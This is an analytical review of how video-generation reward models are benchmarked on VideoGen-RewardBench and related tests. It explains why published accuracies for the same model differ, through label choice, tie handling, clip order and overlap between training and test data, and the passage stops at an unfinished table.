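The table shows which score Liu and colleagues compared with each set of labels in VideoGen-RewardBench.

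| Model | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | visual quality score | motion quality score | text alignment score | average of the three, after rescaling |
| LiFT | video fidelity score | motion smoothness score | semantic consistency score | average of the three |
| VideoScore | average of all five scores | same average | same average | same average |
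| VisionReward | final checklist score | same score | same score | same score |

VideoReward and LiFT had a separate score for each dimension, while VideoScore and VisionReward each had one score that was compared with all four sets of labels. If people prefer clip A for its looks and clip B for its fit with the prompt, a single score can't match both labels.

VideoScore gives separate scores for visual quality, temporal consistency, dynamic degree (how much the clip moves), text alignment and factual consistency. Liu and colleagues averaged them because VideoScore's definitions differ from their own and because its developers had done the same. In *VideoScore*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used the average on GenAI-Bench and even on VBench labels that each concern a single aspect. On their own test set of 760 rated clips, they compared each score with the rating for the same dimension.

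Averaging lowers accuracy when two aspects conflict. In the ratings that He and colleagues collected, clips whose neighbouring frames look alike tend to get higher marks for temporal consistency and lower marks for dynamic degree, so the two partly cancel in an average. On VBench's labels for dynamic degree, VideoScore's average was right 68.0% of the time, while a simple formula for how much four sampled frames differ was right 84.2% of the time. VideoScore has a separate output for dynamic degree, but the test averaged it with four others.

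VisionReward's final score is a prediction of overall preference. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected human preferences on 1,795 pairs of clips and used logistic regression to weight the 64 checklist questions so that they best predicted those preferences. Only 29 questions received a weight above zero. The questions on text alignment have 37% of the total weight, and those on how objects and the camera move have about 12%. The four questions on how much the objects move have zero weight.

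A question can have a weight of zero even if people care about the property it measures, because many answers overlap and another question can stand in for it. The fitting procedure also sets negative weights to zero. "Is it clear?" has zero weight, for example, although its answers correlate with preference about as well as those of many questions with nonzero weights. But the answers on how much objects move have only a very slight negative correlation with preference.

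Xu and colleagues also define a score for each of nine dimensions by adding up the weights of only that dimension's questions. Liu and colleagues could have compared the text alignment score with the text alignment labels, but that score would have produced many ties, because its questions ask for increasing degrees of match with the prompt and consistent answers can give only four different totals. Motion quality has no single counterpart among the nine dimensions, since the relevant questions are spread over several of them, including stability, physics and preservation of shape.

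On GenAI-Bench, where people gave only an overall preference, Liu and colleagues used only VideoReward's text alignment score because, they explain, the visual quality and motion of these older clips differ too much from the training data. VideoReward's accuracies without ties, 72.89% on GenAI-Bench and 73.59% on VideoGen-RewardBench, therefore come from different scores and can't be used to compare how one score performs on older and newer clips. The 72.89% is also weak evidence of how well VideoReward judges the visual quality or motion of older clips, even though the column is headed "overall".

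### Combining scores

VideoReward's three scores have no common unit, so Liu and colleagues used their validation pairs to rescale each score before averaging. Without this step, the score with the widest spread would determine the result for most pairs. Suppose clip A leads clip B by 2 points on visual quality, where gaps are typically 4 points, and trails by 1 point on text alignment, where gaps are typically half a point. A's raw total is 1 point higher. Dividing each gap by its typical size gives A a lead of 0.5 on visual quality and a deficit of 2 on text alignment, so B scores higher overall.

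Rescaling gives the three scores equal influence, but people don't necessarily care about them equally. VideoReward's equal weights are an assumption, while VisionReward's weights come from human choices. Users can also change VideoReward's weights, as Li and colleagues did when they trained a generator with it, giving text alignment a weight of 1 and the other two scores 0.5 each. The overall accuracy of 73.59% applies to equal weights and could be higher or lower with these.

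The numbers assigned to a model's answers can change which clip has the higher average. In *LiFT*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained the model to answer Good, Normal or Bad on each of three dimensions. Suppose clip A gets one Good and two Bads, and clip B gets three Normals. On the 1-to-3 scale that Liu and colleagues describe, B scores higher, with an average of 2 to A's 1.67. To train a generator, however, Wang and colleagues converted the answers to 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05, which puts A ahead, 0.33 to 0.20. This second scale allows exactly ten different averages, which would explain the ten distinct scores that Li and colleagues found.

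Some overall labels are also totals of judgments on separate dimensions. To check the IsoVRBench pairs that differ in overall quality, Li and colleagues asked raters only about the three dimensions and counted which clip won more of them. A clip that wins narrowly on visual quality and loses badly on text alignment therefore ties with the other clip if raters see no difference in motion. VideoGen-RewardBench annotators could instead weigh the size of each difference.

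### Results on VideoGen-RewardBench

The accuracies below exclude pairs that people rated as ties. The first row gives the share of pairs that remain, calculated from the tie shares in the previous section.

| | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided pairs | 53% | 41% | 74% | 83% |
| VideoReward | 75.66 | 74.70 | 72.20 | 73.59 |
| VisionReward | 59.03 | 60.98 | 61.15 | 67.59 |
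| LiFT | 55.97 | 54.91 | 55.43 | 57.26 |
| VideoScore | 47.72 | 51.09 | 50.34 | 50.22 |

VideoReward leads VisionReward by 17 points on visual quality, 14 on motion quality and 11 on text alignment, but by only 6 overall. The overall column is the fairest comparison of the two, because VisionReward was built to predict overall preferences. The gaps on the individual dimensions are larger partly because there is no separate VisionReward score for each dimension.

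VideoReward leads VisionReward by almost 10 points in the *VideoGen-RewardBench* leaderboard average, but by about 5 in the average of the two overall accuracies. The gap is larger in the leaderboard average because six of its eight accuracies each measure a single dimension.

VisionReward is more accurate on overall preference than on any single dimension. This is possible because the overall figure is based on different labels and different pairs, and is not an average of the other three. A score that tracks overall preference will be wrong about visual quality whenever people chose the less attractive clip for some other reason. Suppose the visual quality label agrees with the overall label on 76% of pairs, and VisionReward predicts the overall label with 67.6% accuracy whether or not the two labels agree. It would then predict 0.76 × 67.6% + 0.24 × 32.4%, or about 59%, of the visual quality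 labels correctly, which matches its actual result. To match its results on motion quality and text alignment, those labels would have to agree with the overall label on about 81% and 82% of pairs. These rates are plausible, so VisionReward's results are about what one would expect from a score that predicts only overall preference.

The set of pairs also changes from column to column. People chose an overall winner for 83% of pairs but a winner on motion quality for only 41%, so they had no preference about motion for at least half of the pairs with an overall winner. Those pairs count towards overall accuracy but not motion accuracy, and a model may be more or less accurate on them than on the rest.

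LiFT is also most accurate on overall preference, although it has a matching score for each dimension. One likely reason is that each dimension is scored only 1, 2 or 3, so many pairs tie and a coin flip decides them. The average of the three scores can take seven values, so fewer pairs tie. Averaging can also cancel errors. If one clip is better on all three dimensions and each score independently has a 70% chance of showing this, at least two of the three will be right 78% of the time.

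VideoReward gains less from averaging. Its overall accuracy is lower than its accuracy on visual quality and motion quality. This may be because one network produces all three scores and their errors coincide, or because people don't give the dimensions equal weight.

The dimension figures also don't show which dimension VideoReward judges best, because people may agree more on one than on another, and even an excellent model will match fewer labels where people agree less. In a trial with 100 clips, the raters hired by He and colleagues gave matching marks 91% of the time for dynamic degree but 57% for text alignment.

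### Equal overall accuracy with opposite strengths

Two models can have the same overall accuracy but very different abilities. The ten invented pairs below have no ties, and clip A always looks better.

| Pairs | Better visual quality | Better text alignment | People's overall choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | A | A | A |
| 7–8 | A | B | A |
| 9–10 | A | B | B |

Model P scores only visual quality, Model Q scores only text alignment, and each is perfectly accurate on its own dimension. Model R always predicts people's overall choice. Each model uses a single score for all three sets of labels.

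| Model | Visual quality | Text alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Q | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| R | 80% | 80% | 100% |

P and Q tie at 80% overall, but they would choose very different clips for someone who wants the best of several. For the prompt "a dog on a beach", P would pick a beautiful clip of a cat over a blurry clip of a dog, and Q would do the opposite. Their tie also depends on the pairs in the test. If people had preferred the clip that matched the prompt better in all four conflicts, P would have scored 60% overall and Q 100%.

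Like VisionReward, R is more accurate overall than on either dimension. It makes no mistakes about what people prefer, but its single score can't match the labels for both dimensions when they disagree.

P does not use the prompt, yet it matches 60% of the text alignment labels because the better-looking clip also fits the prompt better in six of the ten pairs. In real test sets, too, a clip from a stronger generator is often better in several ways. A model can therefore beat chance on one dimension by scoring a different one, or by recognising the generator.

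### Whether a dimension label isolates its dimension

The example so far assumes that people's labels for visual quality depend only on visual quality. Li and colleagues tested this assumption with clips where they had changed only the motion. They kept 8 or 12 frames of a generated clip and had the same generator regenerate the frames between them, so that the scene stayed the same but things moved differently. Then they asked raters which version had better visual quality.

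Raters chose a winner on 20 pairs and preferred the original on 17 of them. If the change had made no difference to their answers, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 400 tries. The generator made the new frames with 30 denoising steps instead of 50, which might have made them look worse, but when raters compared single frames on 17 corresponding pairs, they never preferred the original.

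A follow-up with 45 clips supports this. For each clip, the researchers showed raters only the two frames from the moment when the versions differed most. Raters judged 41 of the 45 pairs equal, and the other four split three to one. The raters who watched whole clips had therefore most likely let the worse motion affect their view of visual quality.

The check is small and covers only the effect of motion on visual quality. Its raters were also different from those who labelled VideoGen-RewardBench, where the guidelines limit visual quality to what doesn't depend on movement, so the size of the effect in that benchmark is unknown. Careful instructions may reduce it, but the guidelines' definitions of motion quality and text alignment overlap. Motion quality includes how much a clip moves, and text alignment includes whether the described action takes place, so a clip that should show someone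 running loses on both if the runner stands still.

If motion affects the visual quality labels, a model that judges frames perfectly will predict some labels incorrectly, and one that mistakes smooth motion for good visual quality will get some right. VideoReward's 75.66% accuracy therefore shows how well its visual quality score predicts people's answers about visual quality. Pairs that differ in many ways at once can't show how much of that accuracy comes from the look of the frames.

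A less specific score can even be more accurate. Liu and colleagues compared VideoReward with a version that produces all three scores after reading the prompt, so that the prompt can influence all of them. Keeping the prompt out of the visual and motion scores raised accuracy on motion quality from 72.40% to 74.70% but lowered it on visual quality from 76.31% to 75.66%. The drop is small enough to be chance, but it would also be expected if the videos' fit with the prompt had influenced people's answers about visual quality.

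### What separate scores are useful for

Even imperfect dimension scores can reveal trade-offs that an average hides. In one of Liu and colleagues' training runs, which used the average of VideoReward's three scores, the trained generator beat the original on visual quality for 88% of prompts and on motion quality for 91%, but on text alignment for only 28%. VideoReward itself produced these win rates, so the low text alignment result is only as reliable as its text alignment score. The 72.20% accuracy of that score is therefore more relevant here than VideoReward's overall accuracy.

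Separate scores can also help prevent such losses. When Xu and colleagues trained a generator on pairs chosen by VisionReward's final score, its text alignment score fell from 1.733 to 1.697. They then repeated the training using only pairs in which the preferred clip was at least as good on every dimension. This time the text alignment score rose to 1.766, and the final score rose more than before.

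The score for dynamic content fell in both runs, from 0.053 to 0.034 in the first and to 0.042 in the second. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that training on overall preference can push generators towards clips with little motion, because lively motion and visual quality often conflict. A separate score can detect this only if it responds to the kind of motion being lost. With the published weights, the dynamic content score responds only to camera movement, so it would not detect objects moving less.

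## Why published scores for the same model differ

UnifiedReward's published accuracies on VideoGen-RewardBench range from 37% to 79% with human ties excluded. UnifiedReward is a vision-language model that judges images and videos and writes its verdicts as text. VideoReward's published accuracies range only from 72% to 76%.

The figures come from six papers: those of Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues, and four others. *VideoScore2* presents a model that writes an analysis and then marks each clip from 1 to 5 on visual quality, text alignment and physical consistency. *VR-Thinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of the same name that compares two clips and can request more frames before giving a result. *Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeScore, which also writes an analysis but uses a separate layer to produce the score. *RewardVerse*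 (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that first writes a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for the prompt, and then scores the clip on each criterion.

| Paper | Date | Labels used | Pairs | Model ties, with human ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Jan 2025 | all four | 26,457 | coin flip for LiFT |
| *VideoScore2* | Sept 2025 | overall, visual quality, text alignment | 25,234 | apparently wrong |
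| *VR-Thinker* | Oct 2025 | apparently overall | – | – |
| *Think, then Score* | May 2026 | text alignment | about 26,500 | – |
| *RewardVerse* | Sept 2026 | visual quality, text alignment | about 26,500 | – |
| Li and colleagues | Oct 2026 | overall | 20,997 decided | dropped |

All the pair counts except the last include human ties. *VR-Thinker* uses the column headings "tau" for accuracy with human ties and "diff" for accuracy without them, while other papers use "w/ ties" and "w/o ties".

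The next table gives ties-excluded accuracies for four families of models, with the pairs and tie rules of the papers above.

| Model | Accuracy | Labels | Clips judged | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward (2B) | 73.6 | overall | singly | Liu and colleagues |
| VideoReward | 73.7 | overall | singly | *VideoScore2* |
| VideoReward | 73.8 | overall | singly | *VR-Thinker* |
| VideoReward | 73.2 | overall | singly | Li and colleagues |
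| VideoReward | 72.2 | text alignment | singly | *Think, then Score* |
| VisionReward | 67.6 | overall | singly | Liu and colleagues |
| VisionReward | 67.6 | overall | singly | *VideoScore2* |
| VisionReward (13B) | 68.4 | overall | singly | *VR-Thinker* |
| VisionReward | 69.0 | overall | singly | Li and colleagues |
| VisionReward | 61.1 | text alignment | singly | *Think, then Score* |
| UnifiedReward (7B) | 78.6 | overall | probably in pairs | *VR-Thinker* |
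| UnifiedReward | 58.8 | overall | singly | *VideoScore2* |
| UnifiedReward | 36.6 | text alignment | singly | *VideoScore2* |
| UnifiedReward | 56.4 | text alignment | singly | *Think, then Score* |
| UnifiedReward 2.0 (8B) | 77.5 | overall | probably in pairs | Li and colleagues |
| UnifiedReward-Flex (9B) | 74.5 | overall | probably in pairs | Li and colleagues |
| UnifiedReward-Think (7B) | 79.1 | overall | in pairs | *VR-Thinker* |
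| UnifiedReward-Think | 58.2 | text alignment | in pairs | *Think, then Score* |
| VideoScore2 | 63.7 | overall | singly | *VideoScore2* |
| VideoScore2 | 60.6 | text alignment | singly | *VideoScore2* |
| VideoScore2 | 67.7 | overall | singly | Li and colleagues |
| VideoScore2 | 49.7 | text alignment | singly | *Think, then Score* |

### VideoReward and VisionReward

VideoReward's four overall figures differ by at most 0.6 points. The 72.2% figure is its accuracy on the text alignment labels, and Liu and colleagues reported the same number. *Think, then Score* lists the model as VideoAlign, after its project page, so a reader could mistake it for a different model.

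The papers run the same model on largely the same pairs, so sampling error can't explain the small gaps between their overall figures. Li and colleagues and *VideoScore2* appear to use the same smaller public release, yet their figures differ by half a point. One difference in method is that *VideoScore2* seems to leave out VideoReward's motion score and average the other two. If so, the motion score adds almost nothing to VideoReward's prediction of overall preference, since the average of all three scored 73.6%.

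VisionReward's 61.1% is also a text alignment figure. Its highest overall figure, 69.0%, comes from Li and colleagues, who exclude pairs the model scores as ties. If VisionReward tied on 7% of the decided pairs, settling those ties by coin flip would lower 69.0% to 67.6%. If ties were counted as wrong, a tie rate of 2% would cause the same drop. Either rate is plausible, so the tie rule could account for the whole gap. It is unclear why *VR-Thinker* reports 68.4%.

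Published scores differ much more when human ties are included, even between papers that agree without them. On visual quality, Liu and colleagues and *VideoScore2* both report 59.0% for VisionReward without ties, but 47.4% and 35.9%, respectively, with them. For VideoReward, they report 75.7% and 75.6% without ties, and 59.7% and 53.2% with them. Liu and colleagues chose the best threshold for each model, while *VideoScore2* used its fixed 5% margin for all of them.

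### UnifiedReward

These papers use the name UnifiedReward for at least four models. Version 2.0 and Flex are later releases, and UnifiedReward-Think (also called UnifiedReward-Thinking) writes out its reasoning before it answers. The 77.5% score for version 2.0 therefore doesn't confirm the 78.6% score for the original.

The original UnifiedReward model's overall accuracy is 78.6% in *VR-Thinker* but 58.8% in *VideoScore2*. In *VideoScore2*, it gave each clip three whole-number scores, which the researchers averaged. Some of that paper's ties-excluded accuracies are far below 50%, including 11.7% for one model on text alignment. Accuracy that low would require systematically rating the losing clip higher, unless the paper counts a model's tied scores as wrong. UnifiedReward's 58.8% therefore probably includes many ties counted as wrong.

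Ties can't fully explain the gap, because the two papers still differ by 14 points (67.1% and 53.3%) when human ties are included and no pair drops out. *VR-Thinker* probably had the model compare the two clips directly, since the paper describes UnifiedReward's training as a choice between the former clip, the latter clip and a tie. The two later releases in Li and colleagues' results also seem to have compared clips directly. They tied on only 2% of IsoVRBench pairs, far fewer than one would expect if each clip had received a whole-number score on its own.

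On text alignment, UnifiedReward scores 36.6% in *VideoScore2* and 56.4% in *Think, then Score*. Both papers used the model's separate text alignment mark, so their different handling of ties could explain the whole gap. The scores are consistent if the model gave equal marks on about 40% of the pairs where people preferred one video and *Think, then Score* settled those ties by coin flip, or if it did so on about 35% and *Think, then Score* dropped them. These rates are realistic because the ties-included result in *VideoScore2* implies that UnifiedReward gave equal marks on about half of the pairs that people labelled a tie.

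An experiment in *RewardVerse* shows how strongly the accuracy of written scores depends on the rule for ties. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, wrote a score for each clip in 240 pairs. It gave both clips the same score in 182 pairs and ranked 54 of the other 58 correctly. Its accuracy is 93% if ties are dropped, 60% if they are decided by coin flips, and 22.5% if they count as wrong.

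*VR-Thinker* reports 79.1% accuracy for UnifiedReward-Think, while *Think, then Score* reports 58.2%. The second paper compared the model's overall verdict with text alignment labels. If those labels agree with the overall preference labels on about 82% of pairs, as VisionReward's results suggested, a model with 79.1% accuracy on overall preference would match about 68% of the text alignment labels. The difference in labels would then explain about half of the 21-point gap, and the papers give no clear reason for the rest.

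### VideoScore2

The VideoScore2 paper reports 63.7% accuracy for overall preference on VideoGen-RewardBench, while Li and colleagues report 67.7% for the same model. Part of the difference may come from how each team calculated the model's scores. The VideoScore2 team used fractional scores, which rarely tie. Li and colleagues probably used whole-number scores, since they found ties on 27% of the pairs in IsoVRBench, and they dropped the ties. This would explain both results if whole-number scores tied on 23% of the VideoGen-RewardBench pairs in which people preferred one video, and fractional scores did no better than chance on those pairs.

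The fractions may even make the scores less accurate. The formula printed in *VideoScore2* multiplies the most likely mark by its probability. A clip the model marks 3 with 90% confidence gets 2.7, and a clip it marks 4 with 60% confidence gets 2.4, so the clip with the lower mark ranks higher. A probability-weighted average of all the marks would avoid this.

The paper also describes three versions of the model. The standard version was trained first on written examples and then by reinforcement learning. A version trained only by reinforcement learning was more accurate on this benchmark, with 65.6% for overall preference and 65.9% for text alignment, against 63.7% and 60.6% for the standard version. The developers preferred the standard version because it did better on average across all their tests.

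*Think, then Score* reports 49.7% for VideoScore2, which is harder to explain because it is 11 points below the developers' figure for the same labels and the same text alignment score. If the paper dropped ties or settled them by coin flip, VideoScore2 performed at chance, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. If it counted ties as wrong, VideoScore2's figure makes sense but UnifiedReward's 56.4% doesn't, because UnifiedReward scored only 36.6% when the *VideoScore2* paper apparently applied that rule. No single tie rule explains both models' results, so the runs must have differed in some other way.

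(Published figures for the older VideoScore are also far apart, at 50.2% and 61.1% for overall preference.)

### Comparing two clips or scoring each one

A model given both clips at once can detect a small difference that separate scores would miss. Tang and colleagues tested this on 30 pairs, using the same visual quality rubric for both methods. Direct comparison was right on all 30, while separate fractional scores were right on 25. If the two methods were equally accurate, all five disagreements would favor the same method about one time in 16.

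The perfect result may also be partly due to the order of the clips. In another test, Tang and colleagues showed the model 48 pairs from 16 dimensions, each in both orders. The model changed its verdict on 79% of pairs without a rubric and on 56% with one. A verdict that changes is right in only one of the two orders, so if the model changes its verdict on a share f of pairs, its average accuracy over both orders can't exceed 1 − f/2, which is 72% for f = 56%.

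The same limit applies to a large benchmark where the better clip comes first in half the pairs. A model that scores 80.5% on such a benchmark can change its verdict on at most 39% of pairs when the clips are swapped. If VideoGen-RewardBench is balanced in this way, VR-Thinker must depend less on clip order than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, did in Tang and colleagues' test.

Comparing two clips directly isn't always more accurate than scoring each one separately. *Think, then Score* trained a version of its model that compares pairs, which reached 71.2% on text alignment despite having extra training data in its last stage. DeScore, which scores each clip separately, reached 76.8%. The two models were also trained with different methods, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of comparison, but it does show that a good scoring method can outweigh any advantage of comparing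 clips directly.

### Figures carried over from other papers

Some papers probably report matching scores because one copied them from another, so the match doesn't independently confirm the results. In *Think, then Score*, the text alignment results for VideoScore, VisionReward and VideoReward are within 0.1 points of those reported by Liu and colleagues, both with and without ties.

The comparisons in *Think, then Score* also mix tie rules. Liu and colleagues calibrated the tie threshold for each model, whereas *Think, then Score* describes a predefined one. With ties included, UnifiedReward and VideoScore2 score about 30% in that paper, less than the 37% that random scores reach after calibration. The predefined threshold may have lowered these two models' scores, while the figures carried over from Liu and colleagues kept the benefit of calibration.

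The comparison table in *RewardVerse* seems to combine results from three papers. Its text alignment figures for other models match those in *Think, then Score*. Its visual quality figures for VideoReward and VisionReward match those from Liu and colleagues, while those for UnifiedReward and VideoScore2 match the *VideoScore2* paper. The table therefore lists VideoScore2 at 63.0% on visual quality, from its developers' paper, and 49.7% on text alignment, from a paper that found it much weaker.

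These differences affect the size of RewardVerse's lead. RewardVerse scores 62.3% on text alignment, almost 13 points above the 49.7% in its table but less than 2 points above the 60.6% the developers reported. VideoScore2's version without written examples would be ahead, at 65.9%. The table omits DeScore's 76.8%, although the reference list includes the DeScore paper.

On visual quality, RewardVerse scores 66.0%, the best result in its table apart from VideoReward's. But *VideoScore2* reports 69.6% for DeQA-Score, which rates still images, and 68.9% for DOVER, a 2023 model that judges the quality of ordinary user videos. RewardVerse's result is still notable because it was trained on only 480 pairs, 30 for each of 16 dimensions.

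### The highest results

The highest ties-excluded accuracy in these six papers depends on the labels.

| Labels | Model | Accuracy | Date | Clips judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | VR-Thinker (7B) | 80.5 | Oct 2025 | in pairs |
| Text alignment | DeScore (8B) | 76.8 | May 2026 | singly |
| Visual quality | VideoReward (2B) | 75.7 | Jan 2025 | singly |
| Motion quality | VideoReward (2B) | 74.7 | Jan 2025 | singly |

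The 80.5% figure is more than a year old, so a higher one may well have appeared elsewhere. With human ties included, VR-Thinker scores 71.8% for overall preference, again the highest score in the six papers.

VR-Thinker starts with a sample of frames, eight by default, and can request others when it needs more evidence. Because frames take up most of its limited input, it keeps only the most recently requested ones and writes down what the earlier ones showed. Training rewarded it equally for the overall verdict and for the verdicts on three separate dimensions. Each verdict has three possible answers, so a random guess has a one in 81 chance of getting all four right, compared with one in three for the overall verdict alone. Most of the training pairs came from the 182,000 that Liu and colleagues had collected to train VideoReward.

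VR-Thinker's lead over UnifiedReward depends on which pairs are in the test. It is 1.9 points on the full benchmark but 7.4 points on the longest 10% of the videos, because UnifiedReward's accuracy drops to 72.2% there and VR-Thinker's only to 79.6%.

Tang and colleagues call VideoReward an "oracle upper bound" because its training labels came from the same project as the benchmark. But DeScore, trained on 22,000 pairs of its own, had already beaten VideoReward on text alignment by more than 4 points, so VideoReward isn't a true upper bound.

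None of the five later papers reports an accuracy for motion quality, so it is unclear whether newer models judge motion better than VideoReward. The progress since January 2025 is in overall preference and text alignment.

### What a comparable result needs to state

Two accuracies on VideoGen-RewardBench can be compared directly only if both reports give the following details:

- **Labels and scores:** which of the four sets of labels the test used, which of the model's scores it compared with them, and how it combined several scores into one.
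- **Model:** the exact release and size, since the name UnifiedReward alone could mean any of four models.
- **One clip or two:** whether the model scored each clip or compared the pair, and for comparisons, whether the test used both orders.
- **Ties:** whether human ties stayed in, how the test counted model ties, and how often the model tied. With ties included, the report also needs the threshold and how the researchers chose it.
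- **Pairs:** how many pairs remained after exclusions, and which release of the benchmark they came from.
- **Input:** how many frames the model received. On IsoVRBench pairs where one clip stutters, Li and colleagues raised VideoReward's accuracy from about 72% to 82% just by changing the number of frames. With more than 16 frames, VideoScore2 failed to give half the clips any score.
- **Output:** how the test turned the model's answer into a score, and whether the answer involved chance. VideoScore2's developers sampled its text with some randomness, so a second run can give different marks, while *VR-Thinker* always took the most likely next word.
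- **Origin of each figure:** which results the researchers measured themselves and which they took from another paper.

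## What is kept out of training in a held-out test

Measured accuracy also depends on how much the test has in common with the model's training data. "Held-out" means only that something in the test was absent from training. A test pair may combine two clips the model has already seen, or it may come from generators that didn't exist when the model was trained.

| New in the test | What the model may already know | What high accuracy shows |
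|---|---|---|
| pairs only | the same clips, from other pairs | it learned the labels, perhaps by remembering clips |
| prompts, and therefore clips | the same generators and annotators | it can judge new scenes from familiar generators |
| dataset and annotators | some of the same generators | it hasn't just learned one project's prompts and labelling habits |
| generators | the same kind of labels | it can judge clips with an unfamiliar look and unfamiliar faults |

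A test can have new generators but the same annotators, so a row doesn't automatically include the ones above it.

### How clips leak into a test

Splitting a dataset by pairs can put the same clip in both training and test if the clip appears in several pairs. Li and colleagues had to avoid this with the 164,000 pairs they made for training and validation alongside IsoVRBench. Each pair contains an original clip and a degraded version, and the original always counts as better. There are 70,075 prompts with one original each, so an original appears in 2.3 pairs on average. If the training set pairs an original with a shuffled version and the test set pairs it with a stuttering version, a model that has memorized the original as the winner will get the test pair right without judging the motion.

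Li and colleagues therefore split the data by prompt, which keeps an original and all its degraded versions together. The benchmark also shares no prompts with the training data.

Training labels can leak the answer to a test pair even when no clip always wins. Suppose people preferred clip A to B and B to C, and both pairs are in the training set. Any scores that fit these labels put A above C, so the model will be right on a test pair of A and C even if it has learned nothing that applies to other clips.

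VideoReward's data would have been prone to this because each of its 108,000 clips appears in an average of 3.4 of its 182,000 pairs. If Liu and colleagues had set aside 13,000 pairs at random, a test clip that belongs to three pairs would have had a 99.5% chance of also appearing in training. Instead, they reserved 13,000 pairs from roughly 1,100 of their 16,000 prompts and kept those prompts out of training. When comparing training methods, they reported each method's best accuracy on these pairs, which is likely to be slightly higher than its accuracy on new pairs.

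A random split by pairs is safe if no clip or prompt appears twice. MJ-Bench-Video meets this condition, since every pair has its own prompt and its own two clips. The VR-Thinker model was trained on one part of this dataset and tested on another. *VR-Thinker* reports that retraining the model without any MJ-Bench-Video data lowered its accuracy on the test part only from 75.6% to 75.1%. But the dataset made up only about 4% of the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model gains from a dataset that supplies most of its training data.

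### Generators in both VideoReward's training data and its benchmark

A test with new prompts can still include generators used in training. VideoReward's training clips come from 12 generators, and VideoGen-RewardBench also covers 12. Liu and colleagues classify six of the training generators as older than Sora and all of the benchmark's generators as newer, so those six are not in the benchmark.

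| Training generator | Date | Training pairs with its clips | In VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-2 | June 2023 | 13,000 | no |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Nov 2023 | 13,000 | no |
| Pika 1.0 | Dec 2023 | 13,000 | no |
| Vega | Dec 2023 | 13,000 | no |
| PixVerse v1 | Jan 2024 | 13,000 | no |
| HiDream | Jan 2024 | 300 | no |
| Dreamina | Mar 2024 | 68,000 | possible |
| Luma | June 2024 | 57,000 | possible |
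| Gen-3 | June 2024 | 55,000 | possible |
| Kling 1.0 | June 2024 | 33,000 | possible |
| PixVerse v2 | July 2024 | 58,000 | possible |
| Kling 1.5 | Sept 2024 | 28,000 | yes |

Kling 1.5 is certainly in both the training data and the benchmark. The sample pair on the *VideoGen-RewardBench* dataset card compares a Kling 1.5 clip with one from MiniMax, which isn't a training generator. The two sets therefore share between one and six generators, so at least half of the benchmark's generators are new to VideoReward. These include the benchmark's three open models, because the six newer training generators are all closed commercial products.

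The size of the overlap strongly affects what the accuracy figure means. If all combinations of generators are equally common and only Kling 1.5 overlaps, both clips come from new generators in 83% of pairs. If six generators overlap, the share falls to 23%. The public release names the generator of each clip, so researchers could report accuracy separately for pairs in which both generators are new. That would be a better test of how well VideoReward handles unfamiliar generators than its accuracy on all pairs.

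A new version of a generator is also a smaller change than a new product. Some of the typical faults that a reward model has learned from Kling 1.0 may also appear in Kling 1.5.

Liu and colleagues describe VideoReward's training data as disjoint from GenAI-Bench, but here too one generator is in both: Stable Video Diffusion.

### Three uses of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers call a test in-domain when its clips come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution when its clips differ in kind from that data. Tests called out-of-distribution vary considerably in how much they differ from the training data.

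*VR-Thinker* calls VideoGen-RewardBench a clear out-of-distribution setting, although most of the model's training pairs came from VideoReward's training data. It says that Liu and colleagues built the two datasets independently, with different prompts, generators and sampling settings. The prompts and clips do come from separate collections. The settings may differ too, since Kling 1.5 clips are 704 by 1280 pixels in the training data and no benchmark clip is larger than 576 by 1024. But both datasets include clips from Kling 1.5, and the annotators followed the same guidelines on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. The test therefore shows that VR-Thinker can handle new prompts and clips, but not that it can handle unseen generators.

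*Think, then Score* uses the term in the same way for DeScore. Its researchers wrote captions for real videos and used them as prompts for Gen-2, Gen-3, Pika 1.0, PixVerse v1 and v2, Dreamina, Luma and Kling. All of these generators also supplied clips for VideoReward. Annotators compared the clips on the same five criteria that define text alignment in VideoGen-RewardBench. Their comparisons produced 22,000 training pairs and 1,469 in-domain test pairs.

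The researchers also tested DeScore on GenAI-Bench. This benchmark differs more from DeScore's training data, because its labels are public votes and none of its open generators supplied DeScore's training clips.

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses its own split by generator, with 250,000 in-house clips for training and 50,000 clips from Wan2.1, Wan2.2, Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0 for testing. Annotators watched one clip at a time and marked it as pass or fail on physical plausibility, deformed subjects and fit with the prompt. Five annotators agreed more often on these marks than on comparisons between clips (77% vs. 55%), and agreement was still higher after correcting for chance.

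The researchers then paired clips that passed with clips that failed, even if the prompts differed. They trained on 350,000 of these pairs and another 150,000 in which both clips had passed. Training pushes the two scores in each of these additional pairs closer together, so that the model doesn't give a few good clips extremely high scores. SoliReward computes its score from several layers of its vision-language model instead of only the last.

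| Test | Prompts | Labels | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward, validation pairs | new | same procedure | same |
| VR-Thinker, VideoGen-RewardBench | separate collection | same guidelines | at least Kling 1.5 shared |
| DeScore, VideoGen-RewardBench | separate collection | same five criteria | at least Kling shared |
| DeScore, GenAI-Bench | separate collection | public votes | all new, mostly older |
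| SoliReward, own test | – | same criteria | new |

SoliReward's test is the best of these for studying new generators, because the labelling criteria stay the same. It doesn't show whether the model would agree with people who were given different instructions.

### Why accuracy can rise on unfamiliar clips

DeScore and SoliReward both score higher on some out-of-distribution tests than in domain. DeScore scores 73.4% on its own test pairs and 76.8% on the text alignment labels of VideoGen-RewardBench. SoliReward's accuracy on physics and deformation is 78.48% in domain and 80.08% out of distribution. The out-of-distribution pairs are probably easier, since neither model is likely to judge unfamiliar clips better than familiar ones.

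In an invented example, a model is right on 90% of easy pairs and 60% of hard pairs from familiar generators. On unfamiliar generators, its accuracy is ten percentage points lower for both easy and hard pairs.

| Test of 100 pairs | Easy pairs | Right | Hard pairs | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
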